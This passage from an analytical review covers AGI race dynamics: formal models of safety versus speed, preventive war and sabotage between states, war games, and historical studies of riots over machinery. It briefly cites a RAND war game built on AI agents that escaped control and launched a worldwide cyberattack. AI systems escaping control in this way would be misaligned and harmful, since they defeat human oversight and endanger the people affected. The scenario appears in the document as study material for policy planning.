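The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. With made-up values of π = 0.8, I = 1 and S = 0, a player prefers to go first whenever V is above 1.25. But deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 3.75 if D is 10, or above 26.25 if D is 100. When V is between 1.25 and whichever threshold applies, each player would rather deploy than let the other do so, even though it expects a loss from deploying. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

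Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about what happens if a player holds back. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys anyway, and its AGI is just as dangerous. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the rival may pause too, so holding back can prevent the catastrophe. Both can be right at different times. The model of Roussel and colleagues better fits a government that still has years to negotiate, while Tan's comparison better fits a developer that believes its rival will deploy next week.

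A player who thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has even more reason to deploy first, though if both players think this, at least one is wrong. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and calculates it as D multiplied by the difference in the probability of safety. If D is 100, a player who believes its AGI is five percentage points safer has a premium of 5, four times the value at which a player was already willing to deploy. The people most worried about catastrophe may therefore be the most eager to deploy first.

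Tan's formulas show how much of the income the leader would have to share. As the second player's share, S, approaches one half, being second pays almost as well as being first, and the value needed to provoke early deployment rises without limit. In the example with D at 10, giving the second player 40 per cent removes the suicide region, and with D at 100 it takes nearly 49 per cent. Unequal income from AI therefore matters for safety even if it causes no unrest. However, Tan's result assumes that the second player trusts the leader to pay. Tan also considers making developers liable for unsafe deployment, which would make it more expensive to go first.

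### Spending a lead on safety

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain when a leader would need to slow down. An actor has a safety range, which is the most capable AI it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, which is the most capable AI it has. When the frontier is about to pass the safety range, the actor has to hold back. Racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, which makes the frontier more likely to pass the safety range.

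Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when a profit-seeking firm that leads the race would hold back. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Whenever the best AI is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits.

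In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader may continue for a while, then stops until either safety research or its rival has caught up. Once both firms are level with each other and with the threshold, they advance together at the speed of safety research. The leader gains time by giving up its lead, so a government that wants to stay ahead forever cannot use its lead this way.

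Whether firms race or hold back depends on the risk. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the risk, suitably averaged, is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint between two equally advanced firms is impossible in this type of equilibrium. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing by both firms is not. Between these cut-offs, either can happen. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.

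Fudenberg and Koh give an example in the middle zone, with a risk of 0.9. The leader does well by slowing down if its rival will later slow down too. Against a rival that always races, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. That decision leaves both firms exposed to disaster for a gain of only 1.5 per cent, and it depends completely on what the leader expects the rival to do. If safety research is too far behind, waiting for it is not worthwhile, and even a leader with a comfortable lead carries on.

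*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, they take 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule that limits how much of their computing power goes into research, they take 69 months and the probability is 4.1 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so Gan's contribution is the comparison, not the level of risk. The companies in this model go faster than their safety work can justify but don't give up any of that work, which is a milder failing than racing in the strict sense.

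Gan finds that companies hurry because each wants the prize for arriving first and because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for all of them. The prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in catastrophe probability if the risk at full speed is 75 per cent, and for 44 per cent if it is 25 per cent. Both figures are averages, because the result depends on which cause Gan removes first. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from a twentieth, would reduce the risk only from 75 to 53.6 per cent.

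### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
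| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that might be far ahead or far behind has little reason to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, while a team that knows everyone's takes risks when the race is close. Learning rivals' capabilities therefore lowers the risk at an enmity of 0.5 but raises it in the last row, where enmity is 1 and skill matters more.

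The highest score always wins in these calculations, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory very likely. Its formula gives a leader who is ahead by 0.1 a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and an 88 per cent chance when it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, so the 2013 result is the special case with no luck.

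More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win the race. Whether openness helps also depends on decisiveness. In the main example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9, openness between rivals is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6, and riskier above that. They expect research to be less decisive in its early stages, when nobody is sure what works, and more decisive near the end. Openness about capabilities would then be most useful now and least useful in the final stage.

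One paper illustrates the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up its missiles rapidly. By 1961, when the Americans learned of their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case fits the paper's model, but it is easy to find a fitting example after writing a model.

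Fudenberg and Koh give a stronger reason for openness. If rivals act only once, knowledge can only help a team decide whether to gamble, but in a continuing race it also lets each side see whether the other has broken a mutual slowdown and race in response. This gives both sides a reason to keep to the slowdown. If firms can hide their most capable models until they deploy them, a firm that breaks the slowdown can build up a lead before anyone notices. At moderate risk, the slowdown then holds only if the delay before others notice is short enough, while at high risk it holds however long the delay, because racing is against each firm's own interest anyway.

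### Weaker assumptions

Most of these models have a single winner, but the danger also depends heavily on whether the loser then stops. If the laggard goes on to finish its own AI, the leader's precautions don't protect anyone from the laggard's mistakes. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that in the race without luck, the laggard's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is the level of enmity. In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the laggard's is 0.3. With a gap of 0.45 and an enmity of 0.75, the leader's safety is still 0.6, but the laggard's is only 0.15. If both developers went ahead and their risks were independent, the chance of avoiding a disaster would be 18 per cent in the first case and 9 per cent in the second, more hostile one.

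Each side takes less care if both expect overall safety to depend on the loser as well as the winner, because part of the benefit of its care goes to the other side. In one version of the model from Emery-Xu and colleagues, the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety. With an enmity of 0.9 and neither side knowing its own capability, each side chooses only 55 per cent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's safety counted (unless it was already at the maximum). Enmity is still harmful when safety doesn't depend on the winner alone, but a safe leader no longer ensures a safe outcome.

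More competitors usually increase the risk too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety towards speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Armstrong and colleagues found, however, that extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

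But Gan shows that competitors need not race if none of them can get ahead. If every company published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow down to the pace of the common rule. Access to the knowledge needed to build frontier models would then be as equal as possible, which is the opposite of relying on one developer's lead to gain time. Gan concedes that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that publishing also helps foreign rivals.

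The assumption that safety always slows developers down is easier to relax. Suppose that only half of all precautions do so, and the rest, such as making a model follow instructions reliably, bring benefits that make up for the work they take. The score in the 2013 model becomes c − s/2, and the same reasoning as before gives a leader's safety of 2Δ/e. Halving the delay from precautions therefore raises the leader's safety as much as halving enmity would. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the ability to check AI's work is becoming the main limit on its value, so companies that are good at checking have a commercial advantage. They also warn that companies can profit from deploying unchecked AI, since others bear much of the harm. So only some safety work benefits developers enough to make up for the effort, and a close race can still lead them to skip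 the rest.

However, making a powerful technology safer can tempt states to use it when they would otherwise have held back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes this effect, which is called risk compensation. Depending on how strong the temptation is, the added use can offset part of the safety improvement or make the overall risk higher than before.

Emery-Xu and colleagues separate two sources of enmity, existing hostility and the harm that losing the race would do. Enmity is hard to keep fixed because the second could grow as AI becomes more powerful, even if relations between the states do not change. Enmity also has a less uniform effect than the 2013 model suggests. It makes a team less careful when the team acts once and hopes to win, but it can also give rivals more reason to avoid the race when they can observe and respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a larger β means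 that a rival's progress hurts more, which lowers the first cut-off, (1 − g)(α − β). If the risk above the safety threshold is constant, restraint then becomes possible at lower levels of risk, because firms gain less from racing side by side.

Treating a state as a single actor hides the main problem with the idea that a national lead gives developers time for precautions. Each developer competes with its closest rival, which may be a company in the same city. Suppose again that dropping every precaution saves six months. A country whose best developer is a year ahead of all foreigners has a gap of 2, which is enough for total safety at any level of enmity in the 2013 model. But if its two best developers are a month apart, the gap between them is one sixth, and at an enmity of 0.5 the leader's safety is only a third. The country is still a year ahead, but its leading developer would risk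 losing to the other if it used that year for precautions.

A government could impose a common rule on all its developers, which is where Gan finds the large reductions in risk. In Gan's model, a rule that requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed would not slow the race. Roussel and colleagues note that governments also compete in domestic politics, where an election in two years may matter more to them than the national interest in twenty. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a state that cares a lot about avoiding disasters takes more risks against a rival that cares less, so one government's domestic politics can affect how careful another government is.

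Even in the models with the most realistic developers, a laggard can hurry, wait or drop precautions, but it cannot sabotage the leader's data centres or go to war.

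## Bargaining theory, expert assessments and war games on war over AI

War is destructive, so for almost any war there is some settlement that both sides would have preferred. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fail to reach such a settlement. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, the stronger has a 0.6 chance of winning a war over it, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to the stronger state and 0.3 to the weaker one, so both gain from any deal that gives the stronger state between 0.5 and 0.7.

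States may miss such a deal because each knows things about its own strength that it would rather hide or exaggerate. If the weaker state wrongly believes that its chance of winning is 0.7, it will demand at least 0.6, which leaves the stronger state with less than it expects from war. AI could make these mistakes more common. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capability can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of it are imprecise. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its computers.

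Better information would help with those mistakes, but a rising state could still break its promises later, which is the commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2006 article by Robert Powell as the standard example of how a shift in power can lead to war even when neither side has secrets.

### A shift in power, in numbers

Suppose a declining state and a rising state divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. In each period the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war takes everything that remains. The declining state would win with probability 0.6 in the first period but only 0.1 in the second, because by then its rival will have much better AI. If war costs the declining state c, its choices in the first period are:

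- Attacking is worth 0.6 × 2 − c, or 1.2 − c.
- Waiting is worth at most 1 in the first period, if the rising state gives up the whole prize, plus whatever it offers in the second. By then a war would be worth only 0.1 − c to the declining state, so the rising state offers that much, or nothing if c is above 0.1.

With c above 0.1, the declining state attacks if 1.2 − c is more than 1, which means that war must cost it less than 0.2. (With c below 0.1 it always attacks, since 1.2 − c is more than 1.1 − c.)

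If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.15, it is worth 1.05 to the declining state and 0.65 to the rising one, so both would prefer to split the total 1.2 to 0.8. But the declining state can get no more than 1 in the first period. It would have to trust the rising state to hand over the other 0.2 in the second period, when the rising state would have no reason to do so.

Whether the declining state should fight depends heavily on how far it expects its odds to fall. If it thinks they will fall only to 0.3, it can expect an offer of 0.3 − c in the second period. Waiting is then worth up to 1.3 − c, and fighting would be a mistake even if war cost nothing. Two governments with the same weapons and the same rival could therefore make opposite choices if they disagree about what AI will be able to do.

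How long the advantage will last also matters. Suppose there are ten periods and the declining state's odds of winning fall to 0.1 after the first and never recover. Attacking at once is worth 6 − c to it, and it will now attack if war costs it less than 5, half of everything at stake.

Nuclear weapons weaken the case for attack by making war more harmful. If nuclear retaliation would do the declining state 100 units of harm, a 0.2 per cent chance of it is enough to prevent an attack in the two-period example, even if war does the state no other harm. With ten periods, the chance must be 5 per cent. So a government that expects a rival's lead to be brief should find even a small nuclear risk unacceptable, while one that expects permanent domination might not.

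### What RAND expects

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research organisation, study whether such reasoning could lead to war over AGI. They ask how AGI would affect relations between states if it arrived, leaving aside whether it will.

They judge the pressure for a preventive attack by four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes:

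1. the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
2. how well the available preventive measures would work
3. what those measures would cost
4. how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether as war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger

The expected shift in power creates the most pressure to attack if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to arrive quickly and last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. An attack's chance of success depends partly on how AGI is built. A project that needs a few enormous data centres is easier to stop than one spread over many sites, so Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres if AGI needs computing on that scale. The main risk of attacking is a general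 war, which could bring about the defeat that the attack was meant to prevent.

The two-period example is pessimistic about the last variable, because it assumes that the rising state always takes as much as it can. Britain did not attack the United States when the American economy overtook its own, and a government that expects to live tolerably under a stronger rival has much less reason to fight.

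Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. They think states are more likely to start such a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Another version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which need not escalate into war.

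The two-period example suggests one reason a monopolist might be the more dangerous side. Suppose the only state with AGI would win a war with probability 0.9 now, but only 0.5 once its rival catches up. It attacks if war costs it less than 0.8. This limit is four times the earlier one, although the state's odds fall by less than in the original example, because the monopolist is strong enough to expect victory now. This counts against the idea that a wide lead is good for safety, since a leader could use its head start to stop its rival from catching up instead of to run more tests.

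At least one American analyst has publicly raised the possibility of force. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, said that US agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project, including strikes on data centres. The blog post *Quick Luddite Notes* quotes the South China Morning Post's report of his remarks. Stokes proposed only to prepare for such a decision, but the proposal came from an analyst in the country that is ahead in computing power.

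Expert assessments are few and vary widely. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) notes that AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China has received comparatively little rigorous attention. Uncertainty about AGI also makes leaders' behaviour harder to predict. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language page that carries the abstract of another RAND study, says that leaders who don't know what AGI could do may feel especially strong pressure to act against it. It adds that they may also hesitate to take great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

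### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that neither AGI nor superintelligence is likely to let a state conquer a rival that has well-protected nuclear weapons.

He argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of America's, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. If vast wealth and thousands more warheads have not given the United States much power over North Korea, the economic growth that AGI might bring would not give its owner much power over China.

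To escape this situation, a state would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test in advance. If it took 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only 37 per cent. A rival that saw the danger coming could also add decoys or move its weapons at random. States also look for ways around defences. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

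Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. But he objects to assuming that AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, because then no policy could protect anyone. Under that assumption, a race for AI would also make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

His argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. AGI could help its owner take territory from them, and in some cases less vital territory from a nuclear state. It could also help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Most countries that cannot build frontier models also lack nuclear weapons, so they have good reason to fear a leading country's AI. But they are poorly placed to attack that country, so this kind of inequality is more likely to lead to dependence or a search for allies than to preventive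 war.

Fearon worries more about what happens when access spreads. He expects AGI to make it easier for individuals and small groups to obtain biological and chemical weapons, and to run campaigns that destroy trust within a society. If he is right, rapidly sharing access to advanced AI could reduce resentment between states but make these threats worse.

Even if AI can't undo nuclear deterrence, leaders might believe that it can. Rendall and colleagues warn that unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis. In the same RAND collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever its real abilities. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, but sees more danger in a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. He also expects states whose nuclear forces seem vulnerable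 to build them up, which would create further risks.

A state that is losing ground might also take fewer precautions with its own military AI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states might want to automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. This would be an unusually direct way for a capability gap to cause carelessness, because the weaker state would be relying on AI for a decision in which a single mistake could be catastrophic. Several nations have given assurances that they won't automate these decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would refrain from doing so.

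Experts disagree about whether a faster race would make the period before AGI safer. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the main danger is a long stretch of uncertainty in which states misjudge each other's progress and intentions, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage sees the speed itself as the problem, because fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's case depends on rivals being open with each other, but racing states have strong reasons to keep secrets. A fast race without openness would keep much of the uncertainty and leave less time to correct mistakes.

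### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Michael Mazarr of RAND, who criticises the idea in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, describes sabotage as the core of the strategy, which also includes keeping up with competitors and stopping advanced chips and other AI capabilities from spreading uncontrolled.

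Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it, because the rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. They therefore expect other states to disrupt the project, through covert interference or even physical attacks. Since every government knows this, none would dare to make an open bid for dominance. A state would also lose less through sabotage than through war, so one that would never risk an invasion might still consider sabotage. If the threat of sabotage worked, it would hold back the most reckless projects and leave more time for safety research.

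Mazarr doubts that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects is believable. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state could also block an attack if it reached superintelligence first, which gives it a reason to hurry. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, ready to act on ambiguous signs.

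He also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could win by striking first, and each knew the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, peace depends on each side being able and willing to strike first.

The objection about hundreds of targets is strongest against an attempt to destroy a country's whole AI industry. Delaying a single project would take much less, and a government might be able to deny it. But deniable attacks are hard to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish, according to the editors' summary of Mueller's chapter in the RAND collection. So the kinds of sabotage a government would be most willing to use are also the most likely to become routine.

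MAIM also requires governments to believe that superintelligence is coming and that a rival could use it against them. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), China will probably follow American AI development closely, and American security is probably not good enough to prevent this. But the paper also notes that more influential figures in China than in America seem sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A sceptical government has little reason to sabotage a rival's AI projects, though it might be taken by surprise later, when the shift it had dismissed was already under way.

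Mazarr reports that neither government currently seems to expect sudden defeat. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports say Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr agrees with the Chinese experts. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, with years between a discovery and its military or economic use.

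In bargaining theory, a gradual shift is much less dangerous than a sudden one. If the declining state's chance of winning in the ten-period example falls by only 0.04 each period, from 0.6 to 0.56 and so on, the rising state can make waiting as good as war by offering 0.96 of the prize in the first period and a smaller share in later ones. The declining state then has no reason to attack, however little damage war would do. When its chance of winning fell to 0.1 all at once, no offer the rising state could make in a single period was enough.

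Mazarr's case therefore depends on the pace of AI progress. Rendall and colleagues take more seriously the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, and point to the large role AI coding agents already play in AI engineering. They also acknowledge the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement and production. Faster research would shift military power suddenly only if armed forces could use the results almost as quickly.

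### Promises and protection

The United States might reduce a rival's fear by committing in advance not to abuse its lead. Patell and Guest examine how it could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if powerful AI enabled it to.

The United States might break such a promise because AI could make it so powerful that any penalty would seem trivial, or because its intentions could change as new leaders take office and power changes the people who hold it. Making the promise in public would help only if breaking it carried a penalty, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the country seemed to benefit. They therefore also consider measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to carry out such a threat, though some of these depend on technology that doesn't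 exist yet.

But a rival doesn't have to be certain that the promise will hold. In the two-period example with a war cost of 0.15, the declining state gets 1.05 from attacking and at most 1 from waiting. If the rising state promises another 0.2 in the second period, a one-in-four chance that it will keep its word makes up the difference. Patell and Guest make a similar point without these numbers. The more a rival doubts that AI can give anyone decisive power, that the United States will get that power, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries, the less reassurance the rival needs. The promise may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

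Private ownership of AI companies does little by itself to reassure rival states. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A lead held by an American company could therefore alarm China even if the US government had no part in the project.

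Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would combine this with better intelligence on AI progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and protection against attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. Its aim is for the United States to be able to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

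By the RAND assessment's reasoning, protecting data centres should reduce the temptation to attack them, because an attack would be less likely to work. But it could also make AI development harder to supervise, since Mazarr's list of protective measures includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, and inspectors cannot easily check facilities hidden from attack and espionage. Hardening known sites avoids this problem, though it leaves a rival with fewer but clearer targets. Mazarr also calls for continued investment, but if both countries insist on never falling behind, each may see the other's precautionary investment as a bid for the lead.

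### What happens in war games

Since no state has yet gone to war over AGI, researchers ask people to act out the decisions. RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises simulate the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the players recommend a response to a crisis.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

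Players spent much of the discussion on whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company really had AGI. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Players who thought it would were more willing to consider measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also wanted to act faster than the government's normal procedures allow.

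Players who worried more about China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or holding back China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues also report that players often favoured more investment and looser energy regulations, and saw opportunities to give AI companies sensitive or even classified data.

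The game therefore gives some support to the idea that fear of a rival makes governments hurry, but it is weaker evidence that they would drop safety precautions. Building power stations faster doesn't require skipping any model tests, though bypassing the government's usual procedures could remove a chance to notice that a model is unsafe. The script also has China choose to sprint before the game begins, so the exercise can't show how likely that choice is, and the players' recommendations aren't tested against a real Chinese response.

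Six runs are also too few to estimate how often anything would happen. If none of six independent runs ended in an attack, the true rate could still be as high as 39 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and that would be the rate among players who know that nobody will die. In an article for War on the Rocks, a national security website, Dustin League and William Dawson explain that war games normally have few runs and uncontrolled variables because resources are limited. Players' backgrounds introduce biases that are hard to measure, and games encourage people to act where real officials might wait.

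Researchers can run more games by using AI systems as players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. As the title suggests, they don't know what causes AI players to escalate, so until someone finds out, thousands of such games might reveal more about the AI systems than about governments.

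Role-play is more useful for finding problems that planners have missed. Another scenario in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series begins with a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that have escaped control. RAND ran it four times, again with players acting as the president's advisers, and found that identifying the source of the attack was crucial to the international response. Sabotage would raise the same difficulty, because a government whose AI project failed might not know whether a rival had attacked it or its own system had malfunctioned. If it guessed wrong, an accident caused by careless development could start a conflict.

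In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Michael Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One game can't show how common such misunderstandings are, but it does show that a sincere signal of restraint can fail. That is a problem for any plan that relies on reassuring a rival about AI.

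## Studies of earlier technologies: riots, strikes and votes

Scholars of revolt disagree about who rebels. In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the political scientist Ted Gurr traced political violence to relative deprivation, which he defined as a gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), treat revolt as a threat that the poor can use to get a better deal. The threat is usually temporary, because a bad harvest or a lost war gives the poor only a brief chance to revolt. The rich can buy peace by sharing their income, but they have no reason to continue once the danger has passed, so the commitment problem between states also arises between classes.

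Acemoglu and Robinson argue that European elites gave poorer citizens the vote in the nineteenth century partly to make promises of lasting redistribution believable. A simple example shows why this could prevent a revolt. The poor receive 0.4 of a national income of 1 in each of two periods, for a total of 0.8. Revolting would give them 0.5 in each period after the damage it does, for a total of 1.0. If the rich raise the poor's share to 0.55 but the poor expect them to take the increase back in the second period, accepting is worth only 0.95, so the poor revolt. If the increase is sure to last, accepting is worth 1.1 and they do not.

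Gurr's theory implies that unrest will come from people who lose out because of a new technology. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the ability to cause unrest matters more, and the people who have it may not be the ones who lose out.

### Threshing machines in England

Around 1800, English farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income from threshing, or beating grain out of its husks by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold. In August 1830, riots broke out in Kent and spread across 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. People called them the Captain Swing riots, after the imaginary leader whose name appeared on threatening letters.

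Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines had caused the riots. They located machines through farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, and compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one or more.

That comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers who expected riots may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, and people in places with machines may have been angrier for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument, which is something that influences where a technology is adopted but affects the outcome only through that adoption. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils. Parishes made up entirely of heavy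 clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy clay, and about 0.21 fewer riots each, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

From this Caprettini and Voth estimate that each extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots, whereas the simple comparison gives less than 0.4. The larger number is easy to misread, because the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever advertised one. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect per real machine is about 6.5 ÷ 9, or 0.7 riots. (This is a rough correction, which assumes that the records missed machines at the same rate on every soil.)

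The method also assumes that wheat parishes had no other reason to riot. Soil type is unrelated to spending on poor relief, the mix of occupations and earlier unrest, which supports this assumption. But the average parish had only 0.067 recorded incidents in the seven decades before 1830, so a real difference in earlier unrest between wheat parishes and others would have been hard to detect.

Machines were most strongly associated with riots where labourers had few other ways to earn a living. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the association was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The association was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. These are simple correlations, because the soil method is too imprecise to use on parts of the sample.

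A bad harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the riots. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were never just resistance to technology, and compared them to a wildfire, which needs a dry forest as well as a match. Andrew Meikle had invented the threshing machine in 1786, forty-four years earlier. Even in 1830, about three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riot.

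The rioters were rural labourers and craftsmen who were losing their livelihoods, much as Gurr's theory would predict. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory fits less well. The government sent in the army and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, but reform followed. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) that constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect pro-reform politicians in 1831, and Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year. However, the Act gave the vote mostly to middle-class men rather than to the people who had made the threat, and farm labourers had to wait until 1884.

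The riots may also have held back technology. According to the abstract of an early version of *Rage Against the Machines*, technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published article doesn't repeat this claim, so the evidence is weak. If the claim is true, it is some evidence that unrest can slow a technology down, but slower adoption presumably didn't make the threshing machines that farmers did buy any safer.

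### Electric power in Sweden

A technology can also cause conflict by strengthening workers' position. In the early twentieth century the Swedish state built large hydroelectric plants at Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east, and joined them with a power line. Parishes between the two plants got electricity early only because of their location. Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021), in *More Power to the People*, compared 192 of these parishes with the rest of the country, 2,470 parishes in all, before and after the line arrived.

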